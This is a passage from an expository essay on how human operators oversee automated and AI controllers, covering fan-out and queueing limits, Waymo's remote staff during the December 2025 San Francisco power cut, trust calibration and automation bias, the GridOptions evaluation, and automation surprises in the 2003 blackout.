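Suppose each system can run for 18 minutes before it needs attention, and each interaction takes 2 minutes. After dealing with one system, the operator has 18 minutes for the others, enough for nine interactions. The fan-out is therefore 10.

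Ten interactions of 2 minutes also take up the entire 20-minute cycle, leaving the operator no time to answer the phone, plan for the evening or look at the grid as a whole. The formula gives a maximum, and a sensible workload is well below it. Interaction time must also include the time the operator takes to remember what each system was doing. If that adds a minute to each interaction, the fan-out drops to 7.

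If a storm cuts the 18 minutes to 4, the fan-out falls to 3. Each system then needs 2 minutes of attention in every 6, so ten systems would need 3.3 operators. A single operator would still take 20 minutes to attend to all ten, and each system would run for 4 minutes and then wait 14 for attention. During that wait, a controller in approval mode takes no action, so an overloaded line stays hot, while a controller in monitoring mode keeps acting unwatched.

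Giving each operator three systems prevents overload during a disturbance, but disturbances are rare. On a calm day, three systems need only 6 minutes of attention in every 20, so the operator spends the rest of the time watching and gets bored.

A company can compromise by giving each operator six systems, which take up 60% of the operator's time on a calm day and need two operators in a storm. The second operator could be a colleague who normally plans maintenance or trains in the simulator. This works only if the colleague can join quickly, but someone who has spent the morning planning maintenance will need time to catch up.

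### Requests that arrive together

Fan-out is calculated from average times, so it doesn't show how long systems wait when several need attention at once. For example, an operator with eight of the systems from the calm day spends 16 minutes of every 20 attending to them. If their requests are evenly spaced, none waits, but if all eight come at once, the last waits 14 minutes and the average wait is 7, although the total work is the same.

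Requests that arrive at random fall between these extremes. For a large number of systems whose requests all take equally long, queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = interaction time × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

Load here is the share of the operator's time that the requests take up. With 2-minute interactions, the average wait is 1 minute at a load of 50%, 4 minutes at 80% and 9 minutes at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% adds an eighth more work but more than doubles the wait. At 80%, the fifth of the time that operators are idle keeps the queue short, though managers may mistake it for spare capacity.

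The test of whether there is time for approval should also include the wait. In the earlier example of a line that would disconnect in 10 minutes, detection, judgement and a 3-minute remedy left 2 minutes to spare. If the operator first has to deal with two other requests that take 2 minutes each, approval comes 2 minutes too late.

Sharing one queue among several operators helps when requests bunch up by chance, because whoever is free can take the next one. It helps much less when a single event produces all the requests. This is common in infrastructure, where a heatwave loads many power lines at once and a closed junction delays every train due to use it.

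### Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car is also in approval mode for the decision to go, which means it sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe and waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

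According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions where the lights were out, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

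Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the queue.

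The cars could usually cross dark junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. The requests were a precaution from the early days of the service and had worked during smaller power cuts. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports his view, because the company had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge.

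A second queue formed on the telephone, where the people who most needed to reach Waymo were calling when its staff were busiest. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

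Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some of the stationary robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An employee who takes one request at a time, in order of arrival, can't see which cars those are. A grid operator would face the same difficulty if ten local controllers asked for consent separately and the right answer to one depended on the answers to the others.

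Waymo responded mostly by cutting the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context they lacked. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a product manager who said that cars then don't need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. Internal alerts also warn the company when such requests suddenly increase. SFCTA adds that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems. At a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say when it would have more capacity.

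In effect, Waymo replaced approval of each crossing with one human decision about a whole region, which is much closer to directing. This scales far better because the human workload no longer grows with the number of cars, but it also removes a check on each crossing. Judging by the 7,000 crossings, that check was probably often unnecessary, although some of those cars had presumably asked for confirmation first.

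The check was not perfectly reliable either. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee.

### What a staffing ratio leaves out

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to a blog post by Waymo (2026). That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, although some of the cars are always parked or charging. The agents advise the cars but don't drive them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of them are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines.

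By the fan-out formula, one agent can serve 43 cars if each car runs without help for at least 42 times as long as a request takes. If a request takes 30 seconds, each car must run for at least 21 minutes between requests. Nobody outside the company can check whether this is realistic. Markey's office asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer.

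The formula also shows how a ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail when requests rise in a single city. Suppose all 829 cars had been in the blackout area at once, and each had made a 30-second request after every 5 minutes of driving. They would have needed about 75 agents, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. This is not an estimate of what happened, because the request rate is invented and the cars were not all there together. But a plausible change in the request rate in one city would be enough to occupy every agent.

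Markey's report focuses more on the connection delay. Waymo puts the one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Such delays could matter if a car needed help in the middle of a dangerous manoeuvre. In the power cut, however, cars were waiting for a free agent, so an extra tenth of a second made no practical difference.

Ratios from research are even less useful as staffing targets, because the experimenters choose them. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues) describes a NASA simulation in which each pilot supervised four drones mapping a wildfire, and workload was low throughout. Four may be too many on a real fire, where one pilot may also have to talk to crews on the ground and keep clear of helicopters. Ratios for drones or taxis also don't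 carry over to power grids or chemical plants, where systems run unattended for different lengths of time and mistakes do far more harm.

A company can use its logs to work out how many systems one operator can oversee. It needs to know how often each system requires attention, how long an operator takes to deal with each case, and how both change on the worst days of the year. Counting alarms is not enough, since a single fault may set off fifty alarms but require only one decision.

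### Ranking the work in one display

When several tasks compete, the order in which an operator takes them can decide how many succeed. Suppose three requests arrive at 14:00.

| Request | Time needed | Last time to decide | Finished in order of arrival | Finished in order of urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 14:09 | 14:04 | 14:08 |
| B | 2 minutes | 14:03 | 14:06 (late) | 14:02 |
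| C | 2 minutes | 14:05 | 14:08 (late) | 14:04 |

An operator who takes the three tasks in order of arrival misses two of the deadlines, but could meet all three with the same amount of work by starting with the task due first.

Grid operators rarely get such a list. They have to work out for themselves which alarms belong together and what to do first. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose hypervision, a single display that collects events from all the separate applications and presents them as tasks instead of alarms. Fifty alarms from a storm might become three tasks, each with its own deadline.

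They report no test of hypervision, and the NASA simulation is only a distant substitute for one. In half of its trials, an assistant scored the risk to the mission from 0 to 100 and suggested responses, such as landing all the drones when visibility fell. The ten pilots tended to prefer working with the assistant, but Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant difference in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. With so few pilots and so little for them to do, the simulation could easily have missed a benefit that would appear under pressure.

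Even good ranking can't prevent delays when there isn't enough time for every request. If request A had needed 6 minutes, one of the three would have been late in any order. The display should then show which delay would do the least harm and what the controller will do if nobody answers. It also has to show when tasks depend on each other, as with the taxis that were blocking other taxis.

Operators who direct many AI agents need a similar summary. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, cites research showing that the effort of coordinating agents one by one grows at least in proportion to their number. Zhou's design puts a coordinating agent between the user and the other agents, shows the user progress towards each goal, and reveals the details when goals conflict. No user study has tested the design yet.

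### Shifting work as the load changes

Ranking leaves the operator with the same amount of work. The aim of CODA, a European air traffic project, is to move some of the controller's work to a digital assistant when the controller is busy and back when things are quiet. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes for the assistant. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In the third, it starts the action and tells the controller, who can veto it. These are close to advice, approval and monitoring modes.

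The mode depends on the amount of traffic, the controller's tasks and how ready the controller seems to be. CODA's researchers hope to estimate readiness partly from physical signals such as brain activity and heart rate. The system also uses short-term forecasts, so it can change mode before a peak arrives. Veyrié and colleagues describe a design they developed in workshops with expert controllers, and they don't claim to have shown that it increases capacity.

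The assistant may take over only non-critical tasks, while the controller always keeps aircraft apart and resolves conflicts. Willems and Truitt's results suggest that this restriction is wise. If the assistant took over separation whenever traffic was heavy, the controller would become a passive monitor under the conditions in which awareness suffered most in their experiment. When the assistant takes over side tasks instead, the controller keeps an active job and has more time to do it.

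A similar restriction would suit a grid control room. During a storm, an assistant could log events, draft messages to neighbouring companies and prepare simulations, while the operator still chooses the remedies. This would save less time than letting the assistant do the switching, so it can't replace extra staff if the operator's workload triples.

Even with harmless tasks, dividing work automatically can cause problems. Veyrié and colleagues warn that poor triggers could make the division shift back and forth or change unexpectedly, which would undermine trust and accountability. Suppose an assistant takes over some tasks when the operator's load rises above 85% and returns them when it falls below 70%. At a load of 90%, the assistant takes over tasks worth 25 points, and the load drops to 65%. The assistant then returns the tasks, the load goes back to 90%, and the cycle starts again.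 The designer can prevent this by having the assistant first check what the load would be if it returned the tasks. Here it would be 90%, so the assistant should keep them.

The veto in CODA's third mode is a subtler problem, because the system is meant to use that mode when the controller is likely to be too busy to look. A missed veto does little harm if the assistant has only filled in a form, but it would do serious harm if an automated grid controller had opened a power line. Some operators would also come to rely on the assistant more than they should.

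The system may also misjudge the operator. When an operator does little at the controls for a while, everything may be fine, or the operator may have lost track of the situation and not know what to do next. If the system assumes the operator has time to spare and hands back three tasks, it makes things worse for an operator who is already lost. Physical signals from the operator might help to distinguish the two cases, but they add another measurement that can be wrong.

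Frequent shifts also make it hard to remember who is doing what, so CODA's display is supposed to always show who owns each task. The controller can interrupt the assistant and take a task back.

Letting the operator decide when to shift work avoids surprises, but it adds one more decision at a busy time. Suggestions from the system may not help much, since most controllers in the Maastricht experiment largely ignored theirs. As a workable compromise, the system can propose a change before a forecast peak, and the operator can accept or refuse it while things are still calm. For sudden events, the company and its operators can agree beforehand on a few tasks that always move to the assistant and stay there until an operator asks for them back.

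## Keeping operators' trust in line with reliability

No operator can check everything a fast controller does, and what they leave unchecked depends largely on how much they trust it. People often trust machines too much or too little. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004), a research review. When the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

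### What calibrated trust means

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do.

Reliance is what the operator does, and it doesn't always follow from trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, while a sceptical colleague may approve its plan because another alarm is sounding. Reliance determines whether an error gets through, so calibrated trust here means reliance that matches how reliable the controller is in the current situation. Over-reliance lets errors pass, which lowers the catch rate in the benefit model, while under-reliance blocks correct actions and raises the false-override rate.

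An operator's trust can match a controller's average reliability and still be too high in some conditions and too low in others. Suppose a controller makes 900 decisions in calm weather, 99% of them correct, and 100 in storms, 80% of them correct. It makes 9 errors in calm weather and 20 in storms, an overall error rate of 2.9%. An operator who questions 3% of decisions in both conditions therefore seems well calibrated on average. But the operator questions only 3 storm decisions, so at least 17 of the 20 storm errors go unquestioned. The operator also questions 27 calm-weather decisions, at least 18 of which were correct.

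In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust lacks specificity, because it follows the controller's long-run average reliability and doesn't change with the conditions. Trust can also be too general across functions, for example if an operator trusts a controller's switching plans because its battery schedules have always worked.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices.

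In one flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation watched for malfunctions. For some, the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group had become much worse than the other group at noticing malfunctions the automation missed. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well in both conditions. The sessions lasted only half an hour, so participants had little time to get bored.

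Director-style control may therefore reduce boredom, since giving directions should keep the operator busy, but it may also take attention away from checking what the agents do.

Hiring sceptical people may not improve the detection of automation failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about proneness to complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

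Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output instead of thinking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. A grid operator may overlook an overload because the software did not flag it, or may carry out a bad switching plan because the software recommended it. People sometimes follow wrong advice even after calling up all the readings needed to see the error, so a log of the screens an operator opened does not prove that the operator checked the plan.

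Operators may also accept an AI's mistakes because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a grid operator can approve a plan with one click but has to write an alternative to reject it, the operator will probably approve more bad plans. The operator should be able to reject a plan first and work out the alternative afterwards, if there is time.

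Experts also follow wrong advice, though perhaps less often than the laboratory literature implies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the advice moved them across the study's 25% threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all cases. The rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher, since the AI was often right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

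### Why people miss rare errors

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, even when they aren't lazy. Suppose 80% of bad switching plans and 5% of good ones look odd to an operator. If 100 of 1,000 plans are bad, 125 plans look odd and 80 of those are bad, so odd plans are worth investigating. If only 10 of 10,000 plans are bad, about 508 look odd and 8 of those are bad, so more than 98% of investigations would find nothing. Most people would soon stop investigating all but the oddest plans, and the less obvious errors would get through.

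People miss more targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect in experiments where people searched images for targets and researchers varied how common the targets were. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images were targets. When 90% were targets, they raised false alarms on more than half of the other images.

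A useful grid controller would be wrong far less than 10% of the time. The tasks are very different, but the result suggests that the 30% catch rate assumed earlier for the better controller may be too high.

Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors in these experiments, but it didn't reduce misses where each person already missed more than half, because a majority would then usually miss them too. If three operators each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority of them misses about 65%. If any one of the three can stop an action, they miss only 22%, but they also make nearly three times as many false overrides as one operator would. Real colleagues' judgements are rarely independent, because they have all seen the same long run of good plans.

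People pay closer attention after a recent failure, though perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested how well people overseeing AI agents handled silent defects, which are errors with no visible sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants who missed a defect often remained very confident, even when they had seen the results of the previous round. If the effect fades this fast in control rooms, an occasional planted fault will do little to keep operators alert between tests.

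### Offering several options

Designers can try to keep operators alert by changing what the AI shows them, since they can't make its errors more common. For example, GridOptions, the advice tool in TenneT's Dutch control room, presents several plans with the evidence for and against each.

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version of the tool, which covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. In the evening, the tool looks for substation layouts that would relieve the next day's overloads and combines them into schedules. It compares the schedules on five measures. Two cover how heavily the lines are loaded, in normal operation and after any single loss. The other three cover how much switching a schedule needs and how complicated its layouts are. A table shows the results for each hour and marks values that pass a warning threshold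 in yellow or red. Fairly simple schedules could often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, argue that this display reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, compared with a recommendation that operators can only accept or reject. This is plausible, because operators have to think about the grid to choose between, for example, a schedule that removes every overload with four switching actions and one that needs a single action but leaves a line close to its limit. But an operator in a hurry can still pick the top row.

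Operators must understand an unfamiliar schedule thoroughly before they use it, so showing them a new set of options every day could overload them. In its first deployment, TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist and recalculated only the results for each day. Its engineers planned to revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new schedules with the operators. A fixed list lets operators get to know how each option behaves, but it may not include the best schedule for a particular day.

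Giving operators several schedules to choose from doesn't protect them against an error that all the schedules share. Every schedule in the table depends on the same forecast and grid model. If the forecast puts tomorrow's solar power far too low, all the schedules may look safer than they are, and comparing them carefully won't reveal the error. The tool's developers acknowledge that day-ahead data is usually flawed, and they also want to check the schedules against live data.

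### What the GridOptions evaluation measured

All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the 2025 evaluation. Each operator separately worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed everything without trouble, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and task success averaged 90 out of 100. The average trust score was 69.2.

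The researchers measured usability and workload with only three of the eight participants. They chose two for their excellent results in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the scores, and a third who had done less well. The usability score was 91.7 and the workload score was zero. These are good signs for the interface, but most of the people who gave them were already good at using it.

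Viebahn and colleagues point out that none of the test cases contained poor advice from the AI. The study therefore can't show whether the operators' trust matched the AI's reliability. An operator who accepted every schedule would have scored the same as one who carefully rejected bad ones.

The trust score also can't show whether the operators' trust matched the tool's reliability. The questionnaire covered confidence in AI decision tools in general, familiarity with them, and willingness to use such a tool every day. The operators had little experience with AI, were neutral about relying on it and were positive about its potential. A score of 69 doesn't mean they expected the tool to be right 69% of the time, and the researchers did not measure how often it was right.

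The recordings show how hard it is to judge trust from behaviour alone. Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, where they would open a drawing to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. This shortcut is efficient as long as the schedule is the one they remember, but it would have been complacent if the tool had changed a switch. Adding a few subtly bad schedules to the test would have shown whether operators were being efficient or complacent.

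In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) found similarly mixed feelings among 15 other grid operators, all Nordic. The operators said that a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, and they saw automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools contributed to their hesitation. With 15 answers the survey is only exploratory, but it suggests that operators may distrust a new controller because of the software it replaces. If they avoid using the controller, its good performance won't quickly correct that distrust.

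### Warning when confidence is low

An AI can also warn the operator when it is unsure of its plan. If the warnings were dependable, the operator could leave the AI alone most of the time and step in when it needed help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested whether AI agents could give such warnings.

The agents ran a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. An agent could raise an alarm and name the area in trouble. The alarm counted if it came roughly 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal, because an operator would need time to study the problem. To discourage constant alarms, the researchers gave each agent an attention budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a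 day.

The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a timely warning in 5 of its 8 failures and the runner-up in 4 of 8. In its other three failures, the winner warned only about 10 minutes before the blackout, too late to count as timely.

Most alarms were not followed by a blackout. The winning agent sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the about 130 days it kept the grid running. That is about 16 alarms for every blackout it warned of in time. Some of the others may have been useful, since the agent may have narrowly avoided a blackout. But an operator who has investigated 15 alarms and found a working grid each time may respond more slowly to the next one.

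Further tests suggest that failures are harder to predict when the agent is more capable. The researchers applied a simple alarm rule to two agents, one that took no action and one that searched for remedies. The rule produced valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for the first agent and 10 for the second. When they improved the rule by simulating the loss of vulnerable lines, the figures rose to 21 and 13. A capable agent resolves the obvious problems that cause a passive one to fail, so its remaining failures are harder to predict.

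No human operators took part in the competition, so it can't show how people would respond to the alarms, but there is evidence from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to choose treatments for patients described in case notes, each of whom could have up to three conditions. On the judgements that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. When they were instead told that the AI was leaving the judgement to them, without seeing its prediction, their accuracy recovered only partly.

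This was a favourable test, because the researchers knew the right answers and made the AI withhold every wrong prediction. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. When the AI abstained, clinicians also made a different kind of mistake, leaving more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their work before.

Grid operators might react in a similar way to a display that shows plans for two regions and nothing for a third. They could assume that the third region needs no action. It would be safer for the display to show that the region has a problem, that the AI has found no reliable plan for it, and the deadline for a decision.

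### Giving reasons

Reasons are supposed to help operators tell good advice from bad, but they can also lead operators to stop checking. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested this at NASA with 12 airline pilots in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. The pilots played ground staff who had to divert six aircraft at a time under time pressure, and a flight-planning tool recommended where each should land. In some scenarios the pilots saw only the recommendation. In others they also saw the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, and in the rest they saw that estimate and the reasons for it.

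The pilots trusted the planner most when they saw its reasons and least when they saw only its recommendation. They checked the weather or the airport charts 62–65% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, but 28–44% of the time when they also saw the estimate, with or without reasons. They also followed the planner's advice somewhat more often when they saw the estimate, but this difference was not statistically significant.

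Most of the change in how much the pilots checked seems to have come from the estimate, since adding reasons made almost no further difference. The pilots looked at alternatives about three-quarters of the time when the planner rated its own recommendation as risky, compared with 37–38% when it rated the risk as low. So they did not rely on the planner blindly, but adjusting their effort to its risk estimate is sensible only if that estimate is sound.

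The planner always recommended the best option by its own calculation, so less checking did no harm in the experiment. Sadler and colleagues did not test what happens when the planner is wrong. If the planner had missed a closed runway, a reassuring estimate would have made the pilots less likely to look at the information that could reveal the closure.

Broader research on explanations gives reason to worry about automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies of AI that explains itself and none in four others. Berger and colleagues also found poor results for explanations without feedback, which adds to the concern. Neither result proves that the explanations caused the errors, because the studies also differed in other ways.

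The survey suggests that professionals may be less prone to this bias. Five of the nine studies used online workers paid to complete many small tasks, often on subjects they knew nothing about. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias had such experts. Control-room operators resemble the experts more than the online workers. However, Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were also experts at a familiar task, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

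An explanation is probably more useful if it gives the operator a fact to check. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had British air traffic controllers watch two AI agents handle simulated traffic. The display showed which other aircraft each agent took into account when it gave an instruction. One agent, Hawk, treated a slower aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots and concluded that Hawk was too cautious, a mistake they could not have found from a percentage alone.

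On a grid, the equivalent might be a note such as "assumes the east line returns from maintenance at 16:00". An operator who knows the repair crew is running late can see at once that the plan won't work. The note takes a few seconds to read, while a full account of the automated controller's calculations could take longer than the emergency allows. Falcon, the second agent in the British study, displayed complete plans for all the relevant flights, and one air traffic controller commented that "it is a lot to interpret".

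### Working the way operators work

The British controllers also judged the agents by professional standards. They couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering one aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, and called this over-controlling. When an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, one controller described an "increasing amount of negativity towards it". Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust an agent even if it is safe and they can see what it is doing. Their findings are preliminary and consist of comments, not measurements.

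Such distrust is sometimes justified. Needless instructions take up pilots' and controllers' time, and an agent that plans late leaves less room to handle surprises. Such an agent might keep every aircraft at a safe distance in simulation but still be hard to work with on a busy day. Designers should find out what a complaint about the agent's style refers to before treating it as resistance to change.

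Operators would probably accept the AI's solutions more readily if they matched the operator's own style. In a study that de Rooij and colleagues cite, controllers' acceptance depended more on familiar strategies than on transparency. A familiar plan is also quicker to check. But an AI that has learned an operator's habits may have learned the operator's mistakes too, and its plan will look most convincing when both are wrong. It would also stop suggesting the unfamiliar remedies that make a fast search useful.

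A company could let operators adjust how the AI weighs its aims without having it imitate their decisions. Two experts who tried the NASA planner before the experiment wanted this, so that they could give crosswinds or airport facilities more weight. A grid operator might likewise set the controller to prefer substations that a crew can reach quickly. When the controller suggests a plan outside normal practice, it should flag the plan and show what it gains over the usual one. The operator can then decide whether the gain is worth the extra checking.

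None of these displays replaces experience with the particular system. A British controller quoted by the technology site Stuff recalled that colleagues were nervous when an automatic conflict alert was introduced, but soon gained confidence in it because it was nearly always right and "you learn the small minority of situations where it isn't". *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends training controllers in the strengths and limits of AI agents, so that they don't have to discover all of them on shift.

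A grid company could begin with a record of how often its controller has been right in different conditions. In the earlier example, a new operator who knew that the controller was right 99% of the time in calm weather and 80% of the time in storms would know to check it more closely in storms. The record should also state how many cases each figure is based on, because a controller that made no errors in its only four ice storms may still be unreliable in the fifth.

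## Preventing automation surprise and preparing handovers

An operator can know how often a controller makes mistakes without knowing what it is doing now. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) collects questions that pilots asked about their cockpit automation, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" In earlier work with Charles Billings, Woods and Sarter had named the events that prompt such questions "automation surprises". These include times when the automation unexpectedly does nothing.

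Before an automation surprise, the operator is already wrong about what the system will do and carries on without realising it. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that showed what the automation was doing. Once an aircraft or a grid behaves strangely, there may be little time to recover.

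### Four ways the gap opens

An operator may misread which mode an automated system is in. On the day of the 2003 North American blackout, an analyst at MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest, was fixing an error in a program that checked the grid's security. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, fixed the error, forgot to switch the trigger back on, and went to lunch. The analyst thought the program was in automatic mode, but it was in manual, and nobody noticed until about 14:40, an hour and a half after its last run.

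The automation may also change mode by itself, because of a sensor reading or its internal logic. Suppose a grid controller switches from saving wind power to protecting the voltage when a reading crosses a threshold. An operator who doesn't know about the threshold sees wind farms shutting down for no apparent reason.

A third cause is automation that hides a growing problem by compensating for it. An autopilot can counteract the effect of ice on one wing so smoothly that the pilots notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate. They then take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly, which Woods and Sarter call a bumpy transfer of control.

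Finally, the automation may fail silently, leaving a screen that looks the same as it does on a quiet day.

Woods and Sarter see the greatest risk when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback. An autonomous controller meets the first condition by design, so a grid company has to improve users' understanding and the controller's feedback.

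### How often surprises happen

Automation surprises are common among airline pilots and mostly harmless. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch pilots and estimated that each had about three a year. Fewer than one in ten put the aircraft into an undesired state. Pilots with less experience had more surprises, as did pilots using complex modes or working more than eight hours.

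At the same rate, a control room with 40 operators would have 120 surprises a year, up to a dozen of which would leave the grid in an unwanted state. The figure could be higher for a new controller, because airlines have had decades to find the worst causes of surprise in their cockpits.

de Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to look for causes. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, only 21% put it down partly to trusting the automation too much, while 63% mentioned a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpret most of these "malfunctions" as pilots not understanding the system, because aircraft systems are very reliable. That may be right, but it overrules what the pilots themselves reported.

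Of the pilots who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% noticed it themselves and 7% were warned by an alerting system. This doesn't show that people rarely need warnings, because the survey missed pilots who never discovered that the automation wasn't doing what they expected, and those who died as a result. The survey also suggests that surprises do little to correct excessive trust, since 59% of the pilots said their trust had not changed.

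### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that failed silently

The blackout of 14 August 2003 left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm and displayed a message whenever a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event.

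| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Nothing looks wrong |
| 14:27 | A line shared with a neighbouring company, AEP, disconnects and reconnects | AEP phones at 14:32, but the operators have no alarm |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one | Computer staff get automatic pages but don't tell the operators |
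| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | Nothing |
| 15:32 | A second major line does the same | Callers report strange readings, and the operators suspect someone else's grid |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP disconnects for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line disconnects, and the cascade spreads | The operators know that the grid is in trouble but have not declared an emergency |

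Most of the control room's software kept collecting valid readings all afternoon. Operators could have found the missing lines by checking their screens one by one, but they had no reason to. Other signs were easy to overlook. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took as long as 59. The control room had no map board, a wall display of the whole grid that many other control rooms used.

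The operators believed that no alarms meant no problems, but the alarm system was broken. When AEP phoned again at 15:19 and correctly confirmed that the shared line had disconnected earlier, an operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarm.

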